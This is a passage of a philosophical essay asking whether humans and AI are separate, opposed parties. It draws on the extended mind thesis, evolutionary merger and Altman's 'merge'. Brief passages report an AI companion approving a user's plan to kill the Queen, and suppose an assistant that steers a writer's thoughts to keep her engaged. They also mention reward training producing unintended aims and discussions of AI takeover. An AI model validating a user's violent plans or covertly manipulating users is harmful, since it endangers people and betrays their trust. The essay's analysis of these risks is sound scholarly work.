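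The assistant can also change without her doing anything. Osler reports an example from Robert Clowes in which Otto keeps his favourite places in an app. The company changes the free version to show the ten most popular places instead, and Otto follows the new list without noticing that it isn't his. Someone could also steal Otto's notebook, but Clark and Chalmers reply that a surgeon could interfere with Inga's brain, and the mere possibility doesn't mean she has no beliefs. Changes to a commercial assistant, however, are routine. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users. Users said they objected because something in the interaction had mattered to them, not because they were confused about what it was.

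If the thesis is true, such changes are more serious than they look. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be morally like interfering with the person. An update to Nadia's assistant might then be closer to surgery on her than to a price rise, and the company's ability to make it without asking her would matter a great deal. A program on her own computer that nobody else could alter would be a better candidate for part of her mind.

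Osler thinks tools can be part of a person's thinking to different degrees, depending on trust, durability, personal fit and several other factors. A tourist's metro map is part of the tourist's thinking to a small extent, while Otto's notebook is part of his to a large extent. Nadia's assistant does very well on personal fit but rather badly on durability.

### Habits for an extended mind

Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). According to *The Library Theorem* (2026), he argues there that language models are candidates for this kind of extension. He also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that keep it healthy.

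*Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026), which discusses Clark's proposal, shows why someone might need those habits. While working on a thesis, Adhikari spent hours asking AI systems for explanations and comparisons, and came away with a vivid feeling of having done research but little writing, and remembered less than expected. The paper suggests checking sources, explaining things in one's own words, setting a time limit and always producing something. It offers these as untested predictions for later experiments.

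Adhikari also cites an experiment by Matthew Fisher and colleagues, in which searching the internet led people to overrate what they knew without it. If Otto knows where the museum is, as the extended mind thesis holds, then someone with reliable access to a fact may also know it, and the searchers were wrong only about where their knowledge was. But Otto would be badly wrong to think he could find the museum without his notebook. Good habits would at least include knowing what one can still do without the assistant, particularly if relying on it weakens the skill.

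Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that AI safety requires designing the person and the AI as a single system, and that good habits alone or treating the AI as an outsider to be restrained will not achieve it. They call their approach cognitive co-regulation, in which the person and the AI continually shape and limit each other's thinking.

This requires a division of labour much like Licklider's, in which the person sets the goals and judges what matters while the AI finds patterns and explores possibilities. The AI should also show what it is focusing on, how uncertain it is and, when it can, where its claims come from. It should make sources easy to compare and prompt the user to check when the stakes are high. If Nadia's assistant tells her that a sauce is safe for a guest with a nut allergy, it should show whether this comes from the supplier's label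 or from the model's general knowledge, and ask her to read the label.

The paper goes this far because AI often acts before people start to deliberate. A news feed, for example, selects stories before a reader thinks about them, so checking the reader's final decision comes too late. Some psychologists call this layer "System 0". Gutoreva and colleagues admit that nobody has yet directly tested System 0 empirically or directly validated their own framework.

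Co-regulation is also difficult to measure. The paper suggests using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one party's decisions tells you about the other's. But if Nadia copied every suggestion, her decisions would match the assistant's exactly and the score would be at its maximum. The paper calls such unthinking delegation "cognitive surrender" and warns against it. Its other suggested measure, how far a person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions in matched conditions, would reveal the copying.

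Co-regulation is also in tension with the paper's title. Each side can limit the other only if the two can disagree, and the paper describes coordination between different "cognitive agents". Otto's use of his notebook involves no such coordination. Gutoreva and colleagues describe a very close partnership, which is compatible with the two-party view and does not require either partner to be part of the other.

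### The pencil and the mathematician

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, philosophers and longtime critics of the thesis, think it rests on a simple mistake. They argue that an object can be coupled to a thinker, meaning that each affects the other, without being part of the thinking. They joke that, by the thesis's reasoning, a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician.

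They also want an account of what makes any process count as thinking. Part of their answer is that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while marks on paper have meaning only because people have agreed on one. The words "53rd Street" in Otto's notebook would mean nothing if nobody could read English.

The question is whether the whole system that does the thinking includes the notebook. Clark and Chalmers can say that it does without saying that the pencil thinks, since no single brain cell thinks about museums either. They also don't say that any coupling is enough, and a guidebook that Otto consulted only once would not qualify. On meaning, Clark replied that some of what happens inside the head also depends on convention. A student who solves a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles is thinking, although the overlap means what it does only because logicians agreed that it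 should. This is a fair answer to the demand that every part of a thought have its own meaning, but it doesn't say what thinking is, so Adams and Aizawa can still object on that point.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey the main philosophical theories of what it takes to represent the world and argue that language models satisfy key conditions. If they are right, an assistant's states may have meaning of their own, so the objection about borrowed meaning is weaker against the assistant than against the notebook. But an assistant whose states have their own meaning also starts to look like a separate mind rather than part of the user's.

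Robert Rupert offers a more modest alternative, that thinking is embedded in the world. It depends heavily on outside objects but takes place in the organism. This explains why Otto would be lost without his notebook, without changing the usual idea of where minds are. Rupert adds that human memory has features the notebook lacks, so the two don't do the same job when described in enough detail. For instance, people remember words better if they produced them themselves, and old associations can interfere with new ones.

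Clark and Chalmers would call these differences shallow. They imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. Lucy retrieves the address less efficiently, but she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Later defenders of the thesis stopped requiring external aids to resemble internal processes. Osler describes their example of actors at the Globe Theatre, who used the stage, props and plot diagrams to help them remember an enormous number of parts. These aids were useful partly because they were nothing like memory.

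The Globe example is a good reason to study actors and stage together, but Rupert can agree with that. Once defenders stop claiming that inner and outer processes are alike, they can no longer rely on the parity principle, which depended on the two doing the same job. The choice between the two views then depends largely on which way of talking explains more. Clark and Chalmers partly accept this when they decline to argue about the ordinary meaning of "belief" and say how the word ought to be used. The practical difference is small for Nadia, who would be equally stuck without her assistant on either view. The moral difference could be larger, because deleting the assistant's memory would damage her property on Rupert's view and perhaps Nadia herself on Clark's.

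### When the tool can reason

Unlike Otto's notebook, an AI assistant can draw dozens of conclusions in a minute. This raises the worry that it is a second thinker and so cannot be part of the user's mind.

Osler says that a chatbot can be a thinking aid and a "quasi-Other" at the same time. Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who told his AI companion, Sarai, that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai replied that this was "very wise" and that he was well trained. On Christmas Day 2021 he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Doctors later judged that he was suffering from psychosis. Unlike a diary, Sarai could approve of his plan, and Osler argues that this approval made the delusion feel like a shared reality. If so, Sarai affected Chail partly because he experienced it as somebody else, and calling it part of his mind would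 leave this out.

It is also unclear whether an assistant's store would be part of the user's memory or the assistant's. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) applies the extended mind thesis to AI agents. It argues that a store the agent can consult in about 100 microseconds can be part of the agent's working memory, if the agent's program is built to consult it, but that a store reached over a network in about 110 milliseconds is still an outside tool. Nadia needs several seconds to type a question, so by this standard the record of her clients' allergies might belong to the assistant's mind rather than hers. Clark and Chalmers would disagree about speed, given what they say about Lucy, but their account does not rule out one record belonging to two minds.

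Smart and colleagues concluded that Digital Andy did not have an extended mind. One difference from Otto is that he opens his notebook himself, while a separate app looked things up for the model. An AI agent that decides for itself when to search its memory would be more like Otto and less like a notebook.

Defenders of the thesis can still reply that one thinker may be part of another's mind. Clark and Chalmers accept this for people, saying that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's memory might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. This seems possible, but the partner is still a person who can lie, leave or want different things. Being part of someone's mind in this sense does not prevent a conflict of interest with them.

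### How much of the opposition would go

If the thesis is true, the opposition framing's first claim, that humans and AI are separate, is partly wrong. Asking whether Nadia or her assistant knew about the walnut allergy would be like asking whether Inga or her memory knew the address. A test of "humans against AI" that took away Nadia's records would be testing someone with part of her mind missing. The case is weaker for the menus and letters the assistant composes. The example of the couple also suggests that even a real part of Nadia's mind could have interests opposed to hers.

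The thesis does very little to answer the fear of a second species. That fear is about systems with goals of their own and the power to pursue them, and such systems need not be part of anyone's thinking. For example, a company might set an agent to negotiate with suppliers overnight. If nobody consults the agent while it works, and nobody reads or accepts its reasoning, it doesn't meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions for being part of the thinking of anyone involved.

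Gutoreva and colleagues argue that ordinary supervision breaks down when agents carry out long tasks, and they give this as a reason to replace it with co-regulation. But they concede that claims based mainly on chatbots may not apply to such agents. The same model might be part of Nadia's thinking at noon, when she asks about a guest's allergy, and a separate agent at midnight, when it is ordering her fish.

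## The case from shared origin and shared evolution

Defenders of the continuity view can concede that AI is separate from the people who use it and still argue that the two are related. An agent that orders fish may not be part of anyone's mind, but it writes to the fishmonger in phrases it learned from human letters. Some defenders deny that there is a fundamental divide between people and machines. Others point out that language models come from human writing. Some biologists go further and ask whether people and AI could evolve into a single living unit.

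### The fourth discontinuity

In *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993), the historian Bruce Mazlish argued that there is no real gap between humans and machines. He drew on Sigmund Freud's claim that science had wounded human vanity three times: Copernicus moved the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin put people among the animals, and Freud himself showed that the conscious mind is not in full control. Mazlish described each of these as the loss of a supposed gap, and said that only the one between humans and machines remained. He argued that people became what they are by using tools, and that the same scientific ideas explain how brains and machines work.

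Haraway, who described everyone as already a hybrid, thought that the boundaries between human and animal, organism and machine, and physical and non-physical had all broken down. She did not find this especially reassuring. She called the cyborg the illegitimate child of militarism and capitalism, and said that illegitimate children are often unfaithful to their origins. She hoped the cyborg would be, because she disliked militarism and capitalism. But by the same reasoning, an AI that originates from people in general may be unfaithful to them too.

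In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles defines cognition as any process that interprets information in a context that gives it meaning, so she does not limit thinking to conscious beings. A bacterium that swims towards sugar does this, and so, in her view, does a computer, but a falling rock does not. She still thinks that a language model and a person make sense of the world very differently, since the model has no body. *Artificial intelligence is an oxymoron* treats that difference as decisive and stresses the importance of an organic body for facing an unknown situation as it unfolds.

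Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, thinks there is no point where mere mechanism stops and mind begins. If you cut the head off a planarian flatworm, its remaining cells build a new one and stop when it is complete. Levin describes this as pursuing a goal, and he places cells, animals, people and machines on one continuum according to how large a goal each can pursue. A bacterium deals with the sugar around it over the next few minutes, while a person can work for a result on another continent after their own death. He thinks experiments should settle where a given system belongs, by testing whether the best way to change its behaviour is to rewire it, adjust a setting, train it or give it reasons.

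These four claims are distinct, and a reader could accept Hayles's definition of cognition while rejecting Levin's continuum. But on all four, humans and machines do not differ in kind. If any of them is right, it is a mistake to argue that AI must be an enemy because it is alien.

None of them removes the conflict of interests, which is the other half of the opposition framing. Darwin's gap shows why. People and wolves share ancestors, and a biologist can explain both in the same terms, but that has not stopped wolves from killing sheep or people from killing wolves. On Levin's continuum, greater likeness could even make the conflict worse. A system that can pursue only small, local goals will seldom get in anyone's way, but one whose goals are as large as a government's might compete with people for land and electricity.

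### Made from human writing

The argument from descent is more specific. *Language models and psychological sciences* explains that developers start with a neural network and a collection of text. They hide the next word of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and the training program adjusts the network to make the right word more probable. They repeat this on a scale close to that of the whole internet.

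A language model can learn about jealousy without being taught it explicitly, because it predicts the next line of a quarrel between two sisters better if it has picked up something about how jealous people talk. By the end of training, nearly everything in it comes from something a person once wrote. In that respect it is less alien than a wolf, which learns nothing from human writing.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and values the company wants its AI model Claude to have. It says that Claude emerged "primarily from a vast wealth of human experience" and may be humanlike in many ways, "yet Claude is not a human". Claude can lack lasting memory and run as many copies at once. It may also be less sure than a person that its reports about itself match what is going on inside it.

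Joe Carlsmith, who made the second species argument, wrote significant parts of the document. According to Anthropic's acknowledgements, several Claude models commented on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text. Anthropic also uses the document in training, so new models are now shaped partly by earlier models as well as by the human record.

Anthropic compares making Claude to raising a child, but says the two are quite different. The company has much more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and its commercial incentive might affect which traits it brings out. Descriptions of AI as humanity's descendant should account for these differences, because a company can keep training a model until it sells, a kind of control that parents don't have over the genes their children inherit.

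In the same document, Anthropic also plans for the possibility that the upbringing fails. It asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, partly because training may have left Claude with flawed values, possibly without its knowledge. Among the worst outcomes it can imagine, Anthropic lists a global takeover by AIs with goals contrary to humanity's, and one by a group of people using AI, including its own employees. These warnings suggest that Anthropic does not think an AI's human origins guarantee its loyalty to humanity.

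They might not, for two reasons. First, human writing contains everything people have wanted, so a model trained on it has learned from con artists as well as their victims. Second, developers then train models by reward, which can produce aims that appear nowhere in the writing, as it did for the boat that circled in its lagoon.

Even a perfect inheritance would leave humans and AI plenty to fight about. Brothers contest their mother's will, and the two sides in a civil war usually share a language, a history and often a religion. Because of their common origin, they place the same value on the house or the country, which is partly why they both want it.

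Descent still matters. Anthropic expects Claude to reason in human concepts by default because its training included human text. If so, people can ask a model to keep a promise without first explaining what a promise is, as they might have to with an intelligent octopus. This removes misunderstanding as a source of conflict, but it doesn't ensure that the model will keep the promise.

The constitution also treats humans and AI as separate parties. Anthropic writes that the relationship between Claude and humanity "is still being worked out" and asks what Claude and the company owe each other, which fits a view of the parties as partners. Under the heading "The human/AI continuum" in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the lawyer Yuval Shany objects that Anthropic addresses the document to Claude first and underplays how Claude affects people. He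 contrasts it with OpenAI's equivalent, which OpenAI says it wrote mainly for human readers.

### A model of human choices

If language models resemble the people whose writing they were trained on, the resemblance should show in their behaviour. Marcel Binz and colleagues tested something close to this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They complained that existing theories of the mind each cover one kind of problem. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles but not how they learn or plan. Binz and colleagues wanted a single model that covered all these kinds of problem.

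Centaur is a version of Llama, Meta's language model, trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers collected the results of 160 experiments, with over 60,000 participants and more than ten million choices, and rewrote every experiment as plain text. In a typical one, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and tries to work out which gives more points. The text gives the instructions, then each choice and the points it won. The training changed only a small set of parameters added to Llama.

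They then tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data, and it predicted their choices better than the specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. It also performed well when the team replaced the spaceships in a task's story with magic carpets, when they added a third slot machine, and when they gave it logic problems, which it had not been trained on.

These impressive results support the argument from descent less than they seem to. The original Llama, trained on ordinary human writing, predicted people's choices noticeably worse than Centaur did, so much of the likeness came from the ten million recorded choices that researchers deliberately trained Centaur on.

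Critics also doubt that the likeness goes very deep. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues gave Centaur a memory test in which people can usually repeat about seven digits. Centaur repeated as many as 256. A model of human memory should forget things. Centaur could match people on the tasks it was trained on without sharing the limits that shape their behavior.

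Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the task descriptions with an instruction to choose option A. A participant who understood this would choose A every time, but Centaur kept giving answers that fitted the original task. This suggests that it had learned, at least in part, statistical patterns in the answers and could predict choices without relying on the instructions. For example, someone who has picked the left-hand slot machine nine times will probably pick it again, and a model can learn that pattern from the choices alone.

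Binz and his colleagues can fairly reply that they set out to predict choices and succeeded, and that a model with superhuman memory might still be useful for planning experiments. But the criticism matters to the question of whether humans and AI are akin, because quite different processes can produce the same output. Rupert made roughly the same point about Otto's notebook and human memory.

Even if a later version of Centaur overcame every criticism and behaved exactly like a person in the laboratory, it would not follow that it cared about anybody. An online casino would pay well for a program that could predict when a losing customer was about to give up, because the casino could offer her a free spin just beforehand. The more closely the program resembled her, the more money she would lose. Concern depends on what a system does with its knowledge of people, and Centaur was trained only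 to acquire that knowledge.

### When a pair becomes an individual

The evolutionary argument is about the future. It does not require AI to resemble people at all, since the partners in a biological union can be very different from each other.

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, starts from the fact that living things come in layers. Genes make up chromosomes, chromosomes sit inside cells, cells make up a bee, and bees make up a colony. Each layer was once a collection of separate things that began to evolve as one. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people and AI devices could also begin to evolve as one. He thinks humans are very unlikely to form anything like a bee colony, but that a union with AI is likely and might happen without anyone intending it.

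"Individual" is a technical term here for something that natural selection can act on as a unit. A person and an AI must meet several conditions to count together as one individual.

1. Pairs must be distinct and must vary. If everyone shared a single AI, there would be no separate pairs to compare.
2. Pairs must reproduce, so that an existing pair gives rise to new ones.
3. New pairs must resemble the pairs they came from. Human genes see to half of this. For the other half, Rainey says that it would be enough to copy the algorithms from a parent's device to the child's.
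4. The differences must affect how many new pairs each one leaves.

Suppose that every child receives a copy of the mother's assistant, and that there are two kinds, A and B, equally common at first. Women with A raise 2.2 children on average and women with B raise 2, perhaps because A is better at getting families to the doctor in time. The ratio of A to B then grows by a tenth in each generation, and after ten generations it is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 to 1. Selection has favoured a combination of woman and assistant without any intention to merge.

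Now suppose the company replaces everybody's assistant with the same new version each spring. Every child then ends up with the same assistant, whatever the mother had, so the third condition fails and A gains nothing. This is much closer to how people use AI today. Also, few assistants last two years, while ten human generations take about 250.

Rainey answers the first difficulty by arguing that something outside the pair can supply the missing conditions, which he calls ecological scaffolding. His example is a pond in which bacteria can reach oxygen only by forming mats around the reeds. The reeds keep the mats apart, so mats vary. When a mat grows heavy and sinks, cells from a surviving mat settle on the empty reed, so mats reproduce and the new ones resemble the old. Selection now acts on whole mats, though the bacteria did nothing to bring this about. In time, cells that help their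 mat last longer should spread, even if they grow more slowly.

Two members of his group, Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell, tried something similar with two strains of one bacterium, one glowing red and the other green but otherwise the same. They filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours they threw away half the communities and used the other half to start new ones. When they chose the communities to keep at random, the green cells, which grew slightly faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest communities, the mixtures survived.

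The experiment shows that an outside chooser can make a partnership persist when one partner would otherwise crowd out the other. Citing supporting theoretical models, Rainey also predicts that, with more rounds, the bacteria would evolve ways of staying together without the chooser.

For people and AI, social rules would play the role of the reeds. Rainey imagines a society that requires everyone to carry an AI device and passes the parents' algorithms to their children. He says that such a union "could be readily engineered via societal-level control of behaviour", and ends by worrying about malevolent manipulation. He is right to worry, because experimenters in the laboratory discarded half the communities every two days, and a government that took on this role with families would be doing something monstrous, whatever evolved as a result.

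In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) put the question more broadly, starting from the ways AI already shapes what people see, choose and believe. In *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*, the German news site Heise reports one of their examples, that AI systems already influence how people choose their partners. This may well affect who has children with whom. But a dating app that changes which couples form is part of their environment, like a village dance, and does not become part of the couple unless their children inherit it.

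In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, the biologist Deric Bownds (2025) interprets the main idea as being about cultures, with competition between them turning into faster competition between combinations of culture and AI. This avoids the problem of slow generations, because a country can copy another country's schools or software within a few years. It also changes the claim, because the individual would now be a whole society with its machines. Other biologists had already proposed something similar without AI. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes one theory in which a human band together with its culture became a "sociont", a kind of early organism, more than half a million years ago.

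### What became of the mitochondrion

Advocates of merger most often cite the complex cell, the kind found in every plant and animal, as a precedent for a union of unlike partners. Well over a billion years ago, one microbe took in another, a bacterium that used oxygen to get energy from food. That bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in human cells.

At first, each partner could presumably live and reproduce alone. Host cells varied in the bacteria they contained, and when a host divided, both daughter cells received some. Hosts whose bacteria supplied more energy, or did less damage, left more descendants. Selection could therefore act on host and bacteria as a pair.

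Over a very long time, copies of the bacterium's genes moved into the host's DNA. Once the host had a working copy of a gene, the bacterium could lose the original without harm. It lost other genes because it no longer needed them inside a cell that fed and sheltered it. A free-living relative of the mitochondrion typically has a few thousand genes. The human mitochondrion has 37, and only 13 of them code for proteins. The cell makes nearly all of the more than a thousand kinds of protein the mitochondrion needs from genes in the nucleus, then sends them in. A mitochondrion taken out of its cell cannot grow or reproduce.

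The host came to depend on its mitochondria too. Cyanide kills people within minutes by stopping their mitochondria from using oxygen. The two partners still didn't become equals, because almost all the genetic instructions ended up with the host.

After more than a billion years as parts of one individual, mitochondria and their host cells still have some conflicting evolutionary interests. Mitochondria normally pass to the next generation only through the mother, so pollen does not help spread their genes. In many plants, some mitochondria carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen, so it can put the effort into seeds instead. The plant's nuclear genes have evolved ways of switching pollen production back on.

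Evolutionary success is measured in descendants, but people usually care about other things as well, such as whether they can still decide how to live. By that measure the mitochondrion did well, since there are vastly more mitochondria than there would ever have been of its free-living ancestor, but domestic chickens are also among the most successful birds in history. When Rainey writes that selection would align the "replicative fates" of humans and AI, he means that they would come to reproduce together. This would not guarantee that people could still decide how to live, since an assistant that talked women into having more children than they wanted would meet the same standard very well.

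In a merger like the one that turned a bacterium into the mitochondrion, the AI currently looks more likely to be the mitochondrion, because people decide which models to copy, alter and delete. But a human could also end up in that position. A person who hands an AI her records, then her plans, then her choice of career and husband is moving the instructions for her life out of herself, much as the bacterium's genes moved to the nucleus. She might be healthier and richer as a result and still be unable to leave the arrangement.

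The comparison is weak in one respect, because the bacterium was already a living thing with its own lineage when it was taken in, whereas people make AI. Rainey addresses this in a 2026 article, described in the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* He argues that a lineage can also produce a new component itself and later absorb it into a larger individual. He calls this an autogenic transition, and thinks biologists may overlook such cases because the component first looks like a mere product or tool. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, human–AI systems would still have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. At present, human–AI systems vary, but hardly any reproduce as a unit.

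In its press release on the 2025 paper, carried by the science news service idw, the institute concedes that many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy" but adds that they led to more complex and stable forms. It also says that the outcome for humans and AI will depend less on the technology than on how governments and institutions shape the relationship. This differs from the precedent, because bacteria could not choose how their union developed, and it is a reason not to treat the union of humans and AI as a natural process that people can only watch.

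Becoming one individual in this sense would not make the partners one mind either. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a human–AI combination could have some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation before it was a single thinker. The people in it might still have their own thoughts, and might want to leave. Rainey's account of conflict between levels suggests that, for the combination as a whole, such people would be like cancer cells, which escape the body's controls and multiply for themselves. Bodies have evolved ways of killing such cells.

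## The case for merging in order to avoid conflict

Rainey thinks people and AI could drift into a merger that nobody planned. Altman wants people to plan one because he expects conflict between humans and AI if they don't.

### Altman's argument in steps

Altman wrote *The Merge* as a short blog post and left some of his steps unstated. In full, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, people will build AI that is smarter than they are.
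2. Humanity and this AI will be two species, and each will want to be the dominant one.
3. Only one species can be dominant, so the two will have conflict.
4. Members of one team who care about each other's wellbeing need not have this conflict.
5. Humans and machines can become such a team by merging.
6. A merge is therefore probably the best outcome available to humanity.

He gives the first premise the most support. He thinks a scientific advance eventually happens if the laws of physics allow it, and that only arrogance makes people believe they will never build anything smarter than themselves. If they fail to work out a successful merge, he expects them to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", a reference to the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes a blunter statement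 from his 2016 interview with The New Yorker, that without a merge "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us".

Altman gives almost no support for the fifth premise. He does not explain how electrodes in the brain, or friendship with a chatbot, would make anyone care about anyone else. He was still committed to the idea of merging in June 2025, when he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar.

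### Keeping up with the machines

At a summit in Dubai in 2017, Elon Musk, who had founded the brain-implant company Neuralink the year before, gave a different reason for merging. He said people communicate much more slowly than computers and risk becoming useless as AI improves. Fortune (2017) quotes him as saying that the answer is "mostly about bandwidth", the speed of the connection between a brain and its digital counterpart. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is convinced we need to become machines* (2017) reports that he thought a fast enough connection would solve both the "control problem and the usefulness problem".

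A faster connection between humans and AI would not by itself make human input useful or give humans control. A dispatcher at a taxi firm who could send instructions as fast as she thought of them would be more useful if the drivers had been waiting for her. But if a program already picked better routes than she did, sending hers faster would make the service worse. The faster connection would give her control over the program only if it did what she told it to, so the alignment problem remains.

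Kurzweil predicts a merger more than he argues for one. According to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he expects people to have "fully merged with AI" by 2045, and their intelligence to expand a millionfold. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that hopes to get nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, quotes him as saying at the announcement that the point of humans is to "expand who we are", which is a reason to merge even if AI poses no threat.

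Kurzweil's dates are a problem for anyone who wants a merger as protection against conflict. He told Science Friday that he was keeping both 2045 and his earlier date of 2029 for AI to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. On that schedule, people would live for sixteen years alongside machines that can at least talk like them. If two species are bound to fight, they could do so before the merger was complete.

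Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, worries less about war than about people losing control of events. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay from 2024, he expects everyone to have an AI assistant, then the equivalent of ten employees, then a hundred, then a thousand. He expects these systems to deal with one another in ways nobody follows in detail. He hopes that headsets or earphones that read brain activity could bring a change similar to the one brought by writing, which let people look at their own thoughts and so reason at greater length. He calls augmentation "likely the only way we’ll be able to keep up", but admits that nobody knows whether it would be enough.

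Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to keep people in charge. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes starting with brain-computer interfaces, which could cut an exchange between person and computer from seconds to milliseconds, and perhaps going on to uploading. He hopes for a world with superintelligent machines in which people are more than household pets, as ForkLog reports. If a program has to involve a person at every step, it has less room to form large plans of its own. (The signal may take milliseconds, but the person still needs time to think.)

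Buterin worries about irreversible changes and inequality, and wants a security-focused open-source movement, rather than closed companies, to lead development of the interface, according to CryptoSlate. Anyone can inspect and change open-source code, so a user could check that her implant was not sending her thoughts to an advertiser, or pay someone she trusted to check. Open code protects well against a dishonest manufacturer, but less well against an AI that picked up a bad goal in training, because a company can publish every number inside a language model and still leave everyone unsure of the model's goals.

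### Would one team stop fighting?

Humans belong to one species and have still fought each other throughout history. Altman's own account of conflict explains why, because it applies to any two parties who want something only one can have, whether they are two species or two candidates for the same presidency. Making humans and machines into one species would remove the difference between them but not the thing they were competing for.

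Altman could answer that he asked for a team whose members care about each other, which requires more than belonging to the same species. This is a fairer reading, but it means that care prevents the conflict, so merging may be unnecessary. If engineers can make an AI care about everyone's wellbeing, people have much less to fear from it whether or not they have electrodes in their heads. Implanting electrodes does not itself make an AI care, so an advocate of merging needs to show that joining would.

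Humans and AIs may also be able to avoid conflict without merging. Salib and Goldstein, for example, propose letting AIs trade and own property. Their proposal could fail, but Altman needs a reason to think it would in order to claim that every future without a merge ends in enslavement.

Even if the people who merge come to care about each other and about their machines, some people would still decline to merge, and some companies would still run AI systems with no human part. Ball expects those who merge to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so", because markets reward whatever works best. But if a person with an AI beats a person without one because the AI is fast and never sleeps, an AI working alone might beat them both. Suppose one share-trading firm has a trader with an implant who approves each deal in half a second, and a rival has no human trader. Unless her judgement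 improves the deals by more than the delay costs, the first firm will lose money until it drops her.

Ball has a possible reply, though he makes the point for another purpose. Much human knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but cannot write it down. A baker, for example, can tell by touch when dough is ready. An AI joined to the baker might draw on this knowledge when a separate AI could not, which could keep the pair ahead of separate AIs for a time. But the interface would record the baker's brain activity as she works, and a company could use those recordings to train an AI that did not need her.

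Altman's plan therefore seems to require nearly everyone to join and nobody to run a powerful AI separately. He says that the world needs to coordinate and that this takes time. But governments able to enforce these conditions everywhere could probably also limit the building of superhuman AI, which he thinks nobody can stop. People might accept a rule more readily if it came with new abilities, but an army or company that could gain an advantage by breaking it would still be tempted to do so.

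It also matters what people would be merging with. Altman admits that he has a very hard time resisting the algorithms' influence, and that he was getting "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made a real effort to fight it. This may be part of a merge, as he believes, but it also shows him in conflict with the technology he is merging with.

An implant could make this kind of conflict harder to notice. Ball imagines an AI that makes a writer aware of connections between her ideas that she has not seen. Suppose its training also rewarded it for how long she kept using it, so it favours whichever ideas will keep her at her desk. She can see that a notification on her phone comes from an app and turn it off, but if the AI's suggestion reaches her as a thought, she may take it for her own. Her aims and the AI's would still conflict, but within her own mind, where she might not be able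 to tell them apart.

If so, alignment has to come before merging. Once engineers know how to align an AI, people no longer need to merge with it to avoid conflict, though they may still want to for Kurzweil's reasons.

The best answer to this is Buterin's view that an AI closely tied to a person is less risky than one that acts independently. A slightly misaligned assistant that has to involve a person at each step may do little damage, while the same flaw in an independent system could be disastrous. This is plausible as long as the person can notice a bad step and refuse it, so the argument is stronger for devices that only read from the brain than for devices that also send signals into it.

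### An AI that counts a person as part of itself

Friendship with a chatbot looks like the weakest form of merging on Altman's list. However, Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, gives a reason why a close bond might produce the care that Altman's argument lacks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from the fact that engineers can copy, pause or combine AIs. Asking whether a copy is still the same AI may have no yes-or-no answer, so he treats identity as a matter of degree. An agent's pattern is the set of memories, relationships and traits that make it who it is, and he thinks a rational agent should care about others according to how much of its pattern they carry:

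*S* = sum of (*c* × *w*) over everyone who has wellbeing

Here *w* is how well off an individual is, and *c* is how much of the agent's pattern that individual carries, from 0 to 1. A complete egoist would set *c* at 1 for itself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian would set it at 1 for everyone. Hendrycks wants something in between, and gives less weight to information that many individuals share. His simplified formula divides the credit for a piece of information equally among all its carriers.

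Suppose Nadia, the caterer, has an assistant whose pattern contains 10,000 units of information, and 1,000 of these are memories of working together that only the two of them have. Each gets credit for 500 units, so her *c* is 500/10,000, or 0.05. If the company then copies the memories into 998 other AIs, 1,000 carriers share the credit, and her *c* falls to 1/10,000, or 0.0001.

This is why Hendrycks regards personalisation and privacy as safety measures. He fears a powerful model that treats hundreds of millions of users the same way, because it could destroy any one of them without losing anything of itself. He would rather have AIs that build long private histories with particular people, and he would restrict their autonomy until they had a place in a community. If some AIs then attacked humanity, he expects others to defend the people they were attached to, which he calls "distributed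 self-defense".

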